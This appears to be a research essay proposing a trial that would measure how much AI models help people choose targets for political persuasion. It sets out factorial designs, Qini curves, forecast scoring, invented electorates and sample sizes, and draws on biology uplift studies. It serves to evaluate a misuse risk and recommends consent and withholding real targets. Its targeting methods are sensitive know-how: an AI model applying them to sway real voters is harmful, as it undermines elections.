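In experiments on manipulation published in 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers had about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, finance or health with a model. They counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used the techniques did not reliably predict whether they worked. This supports Anthropic's caution about its own September result, because checking a model against a list of criteria can show that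 it did what a skilled manipulator would do, but not that the manipulation worked.

These experiments avoid the problem of simulated users, but they provide no evidence about target selection because the researchers recruited the participants and chose the topics. Anthropic's test gives the model more freedom to decide whom to address but involves no real people. A company's model could pass both kinds of test, and the company would still not know whether the model can find an audience that a simple rule would miss.

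The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies with the most advanced models must assess if they sign. The concern is damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, especially when people can't tell that someone is influencing them. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess this risk for Europe even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

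The code mentions "personalised targeting" alongside persuasion and deception. The phrase more naturally describes tailoring messages to individuals than choosing a district, an issue or a week, and tailoring has added little persuasive effect in most experiments. A company could satisfy the wording by testing whether its model writes better messages when given a reader's age and party. The code leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they test, so they could also examine the choice of audience, but the phrase doesn't require them to.

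## A trial that would measure targeting apart from content

Persuasion experiments can show whether a model writes well, and AI companies' simulations can show whether it keeps a campaign running, but neither isolates how well it chooses targets. Nobody appears to have published a trial that does, though researchers could build one from methods already used in medicine, marketing and political science.

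### Crossing targets with messages

The proposed trial would use a 2×2 factorial design. Some teams would choose targets with a model and others without one. Separately, some would write messages with a model and others without one. All four combinations would get the same budget, price list and channels, so delivery couldn't explain a difference in the results.

Holding the messages constant takes care, because a plan about the bridge toll needs a different message from one about a closing clinic. Both kinds of writing team would therefore write messages from the same short briefs, which would name the audience and the issue but not who chose them. Each plan would then get two scores, one for each set of messages. The score could be the plan's chance of changing the result.

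targeting uplift = score with the model's targets − score with people's targets, using the same messages

content uplift = score with the model's messages − score with people's messages, using the same targets

interaction = targeting uplift with the model's messages − targeting uplift with people's messages

Here are some invented scores for a budget of 40,000 crowns, given as chances in 10,000 of changing the result.

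| Who chose the targets | People's messages | Model's messages | Content uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| People with a model | 90 | 108 | 18 |
| Targeting uplift | 30 | 36 | Interaction: 6 |

The average targeting uplift is 33 and the average content uplift is 15. A study that only compared people working alone with people who used a model for everything would find a gain of 48, but would not show how much of that gain came from better targets.

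The interaction of 6 arises because the effects of targets and messages multiply. The model's targets raise the score by half in both columns, and its messages raise it by a fifth in both rows, so a better message adds more points where the targets are better. The interaction would show that good targets and good messages reinforce each other only if these ratios differed between rows or columns, for example if the model wrote unusually well for audiences it had picked itself.

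Either uplift could also be negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run "human uplift studies", experiments that compare participants given a model with participants given none. The paper calls the name a misnomer because some of these studies find that access to AI doesn't improve performance.

Nobody should run a covert operation to fill in this table. Researchers can test the messages on paid volunteers who know they are in a study, as Swayable did for campaigns. The targets are harder to score, but there are three ways to score them without secretly contacting voters.

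| Method | What it tests best | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking groups in finished experiments | Audience | Results the planner has not seen |
| Dated forecasts | Place, issue and moment | A later election |
| Invented electorates | All four together | Rules the researchers wrote |

### The simple rule as a baseline

In the invented scores, people working alone do badly because they waste about a quarter of their money on safe districts like Ashwick. An operator who put everything into Brannock, the closest race last time, would score 80 with the same messages. The comparison that matters is therefore

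non-obvious gain = score with the model's targets − score with the best simple rule's targets

With messages written by people, this gain is 10 points. The other 20 points of targeting uplift came from a few sentences of advice. Including the rule adds almost nothing to the trial's cost, since it needs no participants.

Researchers have to fix the targeting rules in advance, because if they try enough of them afterwards, one will look good by luck. They should also test several, since a rule that sounds sensible can do very badly. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment that sent over 53,000 New York college students reminders to renew their financial aid. Picking the students least likely to renew did very badly, although helping the people most at risk of missing out is a common approach. Picking those most likely to renew did well, and starting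 with the students in the middle did best. In one year of the experiment, reminding half the students in that order would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

Almost any planner would have seemed good at choosing targets if the first rule had been the only baseline. Researchers should therefore test the rules on older data and use the best one as the baseline for the trial.

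The trial should also compare novices with professionals, since the two groups may benefit differently from a model. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, though the study's results were generally not statistically significant.

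Suppose that half the planning teams in the invented trial are novices and half are professionals, and that all of them use people's messages.

| Teams | Alone | With a model | Targeting uplift | Gain over the rule's 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 86 | 41 | 6 |
| Professionals | 75 | 94 | 19 | 14 |

The novices gain more than twice as much from the model, but mostly because they learn from it what a competent campaign worker already knows. The professionals gain less overall but more beyond what the rule achieves, which would be better evidence that a model helps to find non-obvious leverage points. A trial that recruited only novices, as most students and online volunteers would be, could easily report a huge uplift and miss the professionals' gain beyond the rule.

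One more set of plans should come from the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. If assisted teams did poorly in a targeting trial, the model's own plans would show whether its suggestions were poor or the teams had ignored good ones.

### Ranking groups in finished experiments

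Campaigns have already run many experiments in which they chose at random who would see a message. In the first scoring method, a planner reads the message and a description of each voter group, and ranks the groups from most to least responsive. Researchers then check the ranking against results the planner has not seen.

The usual tool for this is the Qini curve, which comes from uplift modelling. An ordinary model predicts what people will do, whereas an uplift model predicts how much an action will change what they do. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) traces the field to a 1999 paper by Radcliffe and Surry, and Radcliffe suggested the curve in 2007. *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) gives his formula, which for votes is

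gain = votes among people who saw the message − (number who saw it ÷ number who did not) × votes among people who did not

The researchers calculate this gain for the top-ranked group, then for the top two groups together, and so on until they have included everyone. The curve plots the gain against the share of people included.

Suppose an experiment in Corrie covered four groups of 2,000 voters each and showed a message to half of each group. Among commuters, 430 of the 1,000 who saw the message voted for the challenger, compared with 400 of the 1,000 who did not, a gain of 30 votes. The message gained 20 votes among tenants and none among pensioners, and it lost 10 among party loyalists.

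| Ranking | Top group | Top two | Top three | All four | Qini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: commuters, tenants, pensioners, loyalists | 30 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Model: tenants, commuters, pensioners, loyalists | 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Simple rule: commuters, pensioners, tenants, loyalists | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Random order, on average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

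The perfect curve rises as the people whom the treatment helps are added, flattens with those it makes no difference to, and falls with those who do worse with it. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring* (2026), a study of home blood pressure monitoring, interprets such curves in the same way. Every curve ends at the same point, because the order stops mattering once everyone is included.

The Qini coefficient is the area between a curve and the straight line that random targeting would produce. In this example, it is the number of votes gained over random targeting, averaged over every budget from zero to enough to reach everyone. The model has a higher coefficient than the simple rule, but an operator whose budget covers only one group would gain 30 votes with the rule and 20 with the model.

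*Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing rankings at a fixed budget. The method works with any ranking, whether it comes from an algorithm, an expert or a points system, and measures how much it improves on a random choice of the same number of people. Imai and Li show that the number has to be the same because a bad rule that treats 80% of people can produce a better average outcome than a good rule that treats 20%, just by treating more of them.

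A Qini curve also counts every vote equally, so researchers would have to multiply the gains by pivotality before using them to compare places.

The method's main flaw is noise. With 1,000 people on each side, the standard error of each group's gain is about 22 votes, so the Corrie experiment can't establish whether commuters really respond more than tenants. A repeat could easily reverse their order and make the model's ranking perfect. *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) illustrates the problem with a plot of how much the Qini curve varies across 100 runs of a simulated experiment.

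Averaging a planner's results over 100 such experiments would cut the error to a tenth. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) provides confidence intervals for the Qini coefficient and similar measures, so researchers can at least report how uncertain a score is.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the planner may have ranked the groups badly or the groups may all have responded alike. To tell which, researchers can train an algorithm on half of an experiment's participants and see how well it ranks the other half. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reports a similar test on an advertising campaign about climate change. The algorithm's predictions correlated with the real effects among people it had not been trained on, including some who reacted negatively. If an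 algorithm trained on thousands of real responses can't find any difference between groups, the experiment can't be used to test a planner.

Finally, the calculation normally assumes that a message affects only the people who receive it, but posts spread, as the Russian ones did among committed Republicans in 2016. *Qini Curve Estimation under Clustered Network Interference* (2025) extends the method to cases where people in a cluster influence one another. To use it, researchers would need to know who belongs to which cluster.

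### Forecasts with a date on them

In the second method, planners record forecasts before a real election, so no model can have memorised the result, and researchers score the forecasts afterwards. A planner might estimate the chance that each district's margin will be within one point, or name the issues that will separate voters who switch parties from those who stay.

The Brier score suits forecasts of this kind. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives Corrie a 30% chance of finishing within one point because it has a new boundary and a retiring member, while a rule based on the last result gives it 5%.

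| What happens in Corrie | Model's score | Rule's score |
|---|---|---|
| It finishes within one point | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| It does not | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The model gains much more when it is right than it loses when it is wrong, but over many forecasts like this, it beats the rule only if more than 17.5% of such districts turn out to be close. A planner that produces an exciting story about every district would soon fall behind the rule.

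Forecasts about issues need more preparation. After an election, commentators can explain the result by almost any issue, so researchers must decide beforehand which survey question they will use to score the forecast. "The toll will be important" is too vague to score. Researchers could score "Among people who switched parties in Tarn, more will name the toll than housing" if they had arranged to survey those people.

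The method's main flaw is that it tests whether the planner can predict what will happen, while choosing targets depends on what would happen if someone intervened. A planner could correctly forecast that the toll will decide the election in Tarn, but that might be because every angry commuter has already switched, which would leave an operator nobody to persuade.

An election also provides fewer independent tests than it has districts. If one party does three points better than expected across the country, forecasts for 200 districts may all fail for the same reason. A planner would need to do well in several elections, preferably in different countries, before anyone could be confident that it was skilled.

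### Invented electorates with exact answers

The third method uses a simulated electorate instead of a real one, so the researchers already know what causes voters' responses. They write a program that specifies how every group responds to every issue in every week, and add a few links between events and issues, such as a ferry closure that makes the bridge toll matter more. The planner has no access to the program. It receives the documents that such a country would produce, including council minutes, company filings, old results and polls with realistic errors.

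Suppose the country has 12 districts, 8 issues, 5 audiences and 6 possible weeks. That makes 2,880 targets, which a computer can score in moments. Letting an operator split the money equally between two targets adds only about 4.1 million pairs. Researchers therefore know exactly which plan is best and how far each planner fell short of it.

A benchmark from June 2026 already uses this approach for a much smaller problem. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) created 600 elections with five voters each. A model plays one voter, sees the other four ballots, and decides whether voting insincerely would produce a winner it prefers. For instance, someone whose favourite can't win might do better by voting for their second choice. A program the paper calls an oracle tries every ballot the voter could cast, at most 120, so nobody has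 to judge the model's reasoning.

The paper so far reports results only for simple baselines, not for language models. Where an insincere vote could help, a ballot picked at random succeeded 22% of the time. That figure ranged from 13% under one voting system to 30% under another, so a model's 30% success rate might reflect skill or none, depending on the system. A targeting trial would likewise need to report how often a random plan does well.

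In half of the benchmark's 600 elections, a voter could do no better than vote honestly. A similar feature would be especially valuable in a test of planners, so half of the invented countries should have no target that beats the simple rule. A model that always picks a surprising district would do badly in these countries, though it would do well in the others. The benchmark also distinguishes between finding any improvement and finding the best one. Likewise, a planner that beats the rule by a little deserves less credit than one that finds the best target.

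The simulated voters in this method follow fixed equations, so their responses can't reflect the planner's assumptions, as they could in Anthropic's simulated campaigns, where Claude plays the public. The equations reflect the researchers' assumptions instead, which is the method's main flaw. A high score shows that a planner can find the kind of connection that researchers think of planting. If a ferry company appears in the documents only when it matters, a model will learn to treat any ferry company as a clue.

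Researchers can reduce this problem by including many companies, disputes and boundary changes that make no difference, and by having a program choose at random which links are real. They can also take effect sizes from field experiments. But they can't learn how many districts like Corrie exist in a real country by studying an invented one. If a model beat the simple rule in the invented countries but lost to it in finished experiments, the most natural conclusion would be that its skill at solving puzzles doesn't carry over to real targeting.

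### How many people the trial needs

The number of voters in each arm of an experiment that compares two percentages is roughly

voters per arm = 16 × share × (1 − share) ÷ effect²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a message's effect at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² people in each group, where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the change in that share caused by the message. If voters are evenly split and the message raises the candidate's share by one percentage point, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01², or 40,000 people. The experiment therefore needs 80,000 people, half of whom see the message.

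Comparing a message's effect on two audiences takes more people than measuring its average effect. Suppose that commuters and other voters each make up half the sample, and that the message moves commuters one point more than it moves other voters. Each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a one-point difference between the groups as to detect a one-point average effect.

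| What the experiment has to detect | Voters in total |
|---|---|
| An average effect of one point | 80,000 |
| A one-point difference between two equal groups' effects | 320,000 |
| A half-point difference between two equal groups' effects | 1,280,000 |

Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes what happens when researchers ignore this. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A planner who searched small experiments for responsive groups would therefore mostly find flukes and exaggerated effects.

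Even these numbers may be too low. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. At that level, the trial would need about 68,000 voters per arm instead of 40,000. Few researchers could afford that, which is a good reason to reuse experiments that campaigns have already paid for.

The trial also needs enough planning teams, but this requirement is much more manageable. Every target in an invented electorate has an exact score, so the only noise comes from differences between teams. If the standard deviation of teams' scores is 40, detecting the targeting uplift of 30 would take about 28 teams with a model and 28 without. Detecting the non-obvious gain of 10 would take about 130 teams with a model, even though the rule's score is known exactly, because smaller gains are harder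 to detect. A trial with 28 teams in each group could therefore establish that the model helps without establishing whether it beats the index-card rule.

Measuring the interaction would be impractical if each team's targets were paired with only one set of messages. Detecting a 6-point interaction would take (2 × 33 ÷ 6)², or 121, times as many teams as detecting the average targeting uplift of 33 points. Scoring every target with both sets of messages removes most of the noise from differences between teams, since each team is then compared with itself.

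### What biology trials can teach

The closest models for such a trial come from biology, where researchers want to know whether AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies reviewed by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to have reported a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

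A much larger trial followed that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with some safety filters switched off. Using harmless materials, they attempted tasks of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the people with a model, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

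Several features would transfer well to a targeting trial. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, so that inexperience would not hide what the models could do. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers also tracked each step and found that people with a model tended to get further, though they finished no more often. In a targeting trial, the equivalent steps might be noticing the ferry announcement, connecting it with the toll, and working out that Tarn is close enough to matter.

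The trial also shows how a sample can turn out to be too small. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed, and outside experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. So few succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. A targeting trial should start with a pilot to check that the tasks set in the invented countries are neither impossible nor trivial.

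METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. A targeting trial should be cheaper because it needs no laboratory, but it could take just as long if it has to wait for an election.

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical tests at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory study with volunteers, concludes that a rich description of how AI changes people's work is more useful than a yes-or-no result. That view is reasonable for a small laboratory study, where an observer can see someone contaminate a sample. It is less convincing for targeting, because a description of a planner's reasoning can't show whether the planner chose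 a good target.

The comparison with biology fails in two other ways. The trial needs three imperfect scoring methods instead of one good test because no instrument can measure the value of a target the way a machine can count living cells. The harmless virus in the laboratory also had the same biology as a dangerous one, while an invented electorate follows only the rules its designers wrote.

Targeting is desk work and takes no manual skill. In that respect it is closer to the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, which participants did entirely on computers, than to laboratory work. In that study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The weak laboratory results are therefore little reason to expect weak results in targeting.

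A leverage point can also lose its value once rivals find it, whereas growing cells doesn't get harder when other people do it. If many operators asked the same model, it might recommend Tarn to all of them. There are only 30,000 people to reach there, so the price of their attention would rise. A trial that scores each plan separately would overstate what the operators could achieve if they all acted.

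### Memorised results and contaminated groups

The safest protection against memorised results is to use unpublished experiments, which campaigns might share if the researchers agree to keep them private until the trial is over. Researchers can also score the model separately on published and unpublished experiments, as the team that tested GPT-4's forecasts did.

Web access makes this harder. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one set of questions early. Planners need to read local news, so they could search a frozen archive of pages from before the experiment. The teams without a model should get the same archive, or the trial would partly measure the value of the documents.

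The trial should use the same model throughout. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen a model start refusing more requests after an unannounced update. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them, which was realistic but means their result describes a changing mix of models.

Teams assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, sometimes without noticing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the computers they supplied, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasional use. Supervised sessions of a few hours would limit this problem in a targeting trial, and such short sessions are more realistic for planning a campaign than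 for building a virus.

Researchers must also decide whether the model may refuse requests. In Aguirre and colleagues' hacking study, half of the participants who had AI met refusals. The trial should test both a helpful-only model and an ordinary one. The two could give similar results because most questions about targets look innocent.

### Consent and publication

The planners should know that they are helping to measure a possible misuse of AI, and should be free to leave and still be paid for the time they have spent. Volunteers who read the messages should know that they are in a study. The messages should contain no false claims, and nobody should post them publicly.

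People who took part in finished experiments may have agreed to answer a survey, but not to help test whether a language model can find the voters who are easiest to sway. Researchers can reduce the risk to them by giving planners only descriptions of large groups, with no names or individual records. An independent ethics board should decide whether the original consent covers this use.

The results could help operators if they included the targets. A Qini curve shows what share of people a planner targeted and how many votes it gained, without identifying those people. Researchers could publish the curves, the margins of error, the simple rules, the model versions and the time each team had. They should withhold the names of responsive groups, the real districts and issues, and the model's explanations of its choices. For dated forecasts, they could give a sealed copy to an outside organisation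 before the vote and publish only the scores afterwards. The targets should stay private even after the vote, since a group that was easy to persuade may still be so at the next election.

Too much secrecy would make the scores useless. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' work before authorising it. A targeting trial could use a similar board that includes people who run elections.

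Researchers could publish the invented countries from the start, because a list of the best targets in a country that doesn't exist is no use to an operator. They would hold back only the countries they want to use again, since future models may train on whatever appears online.
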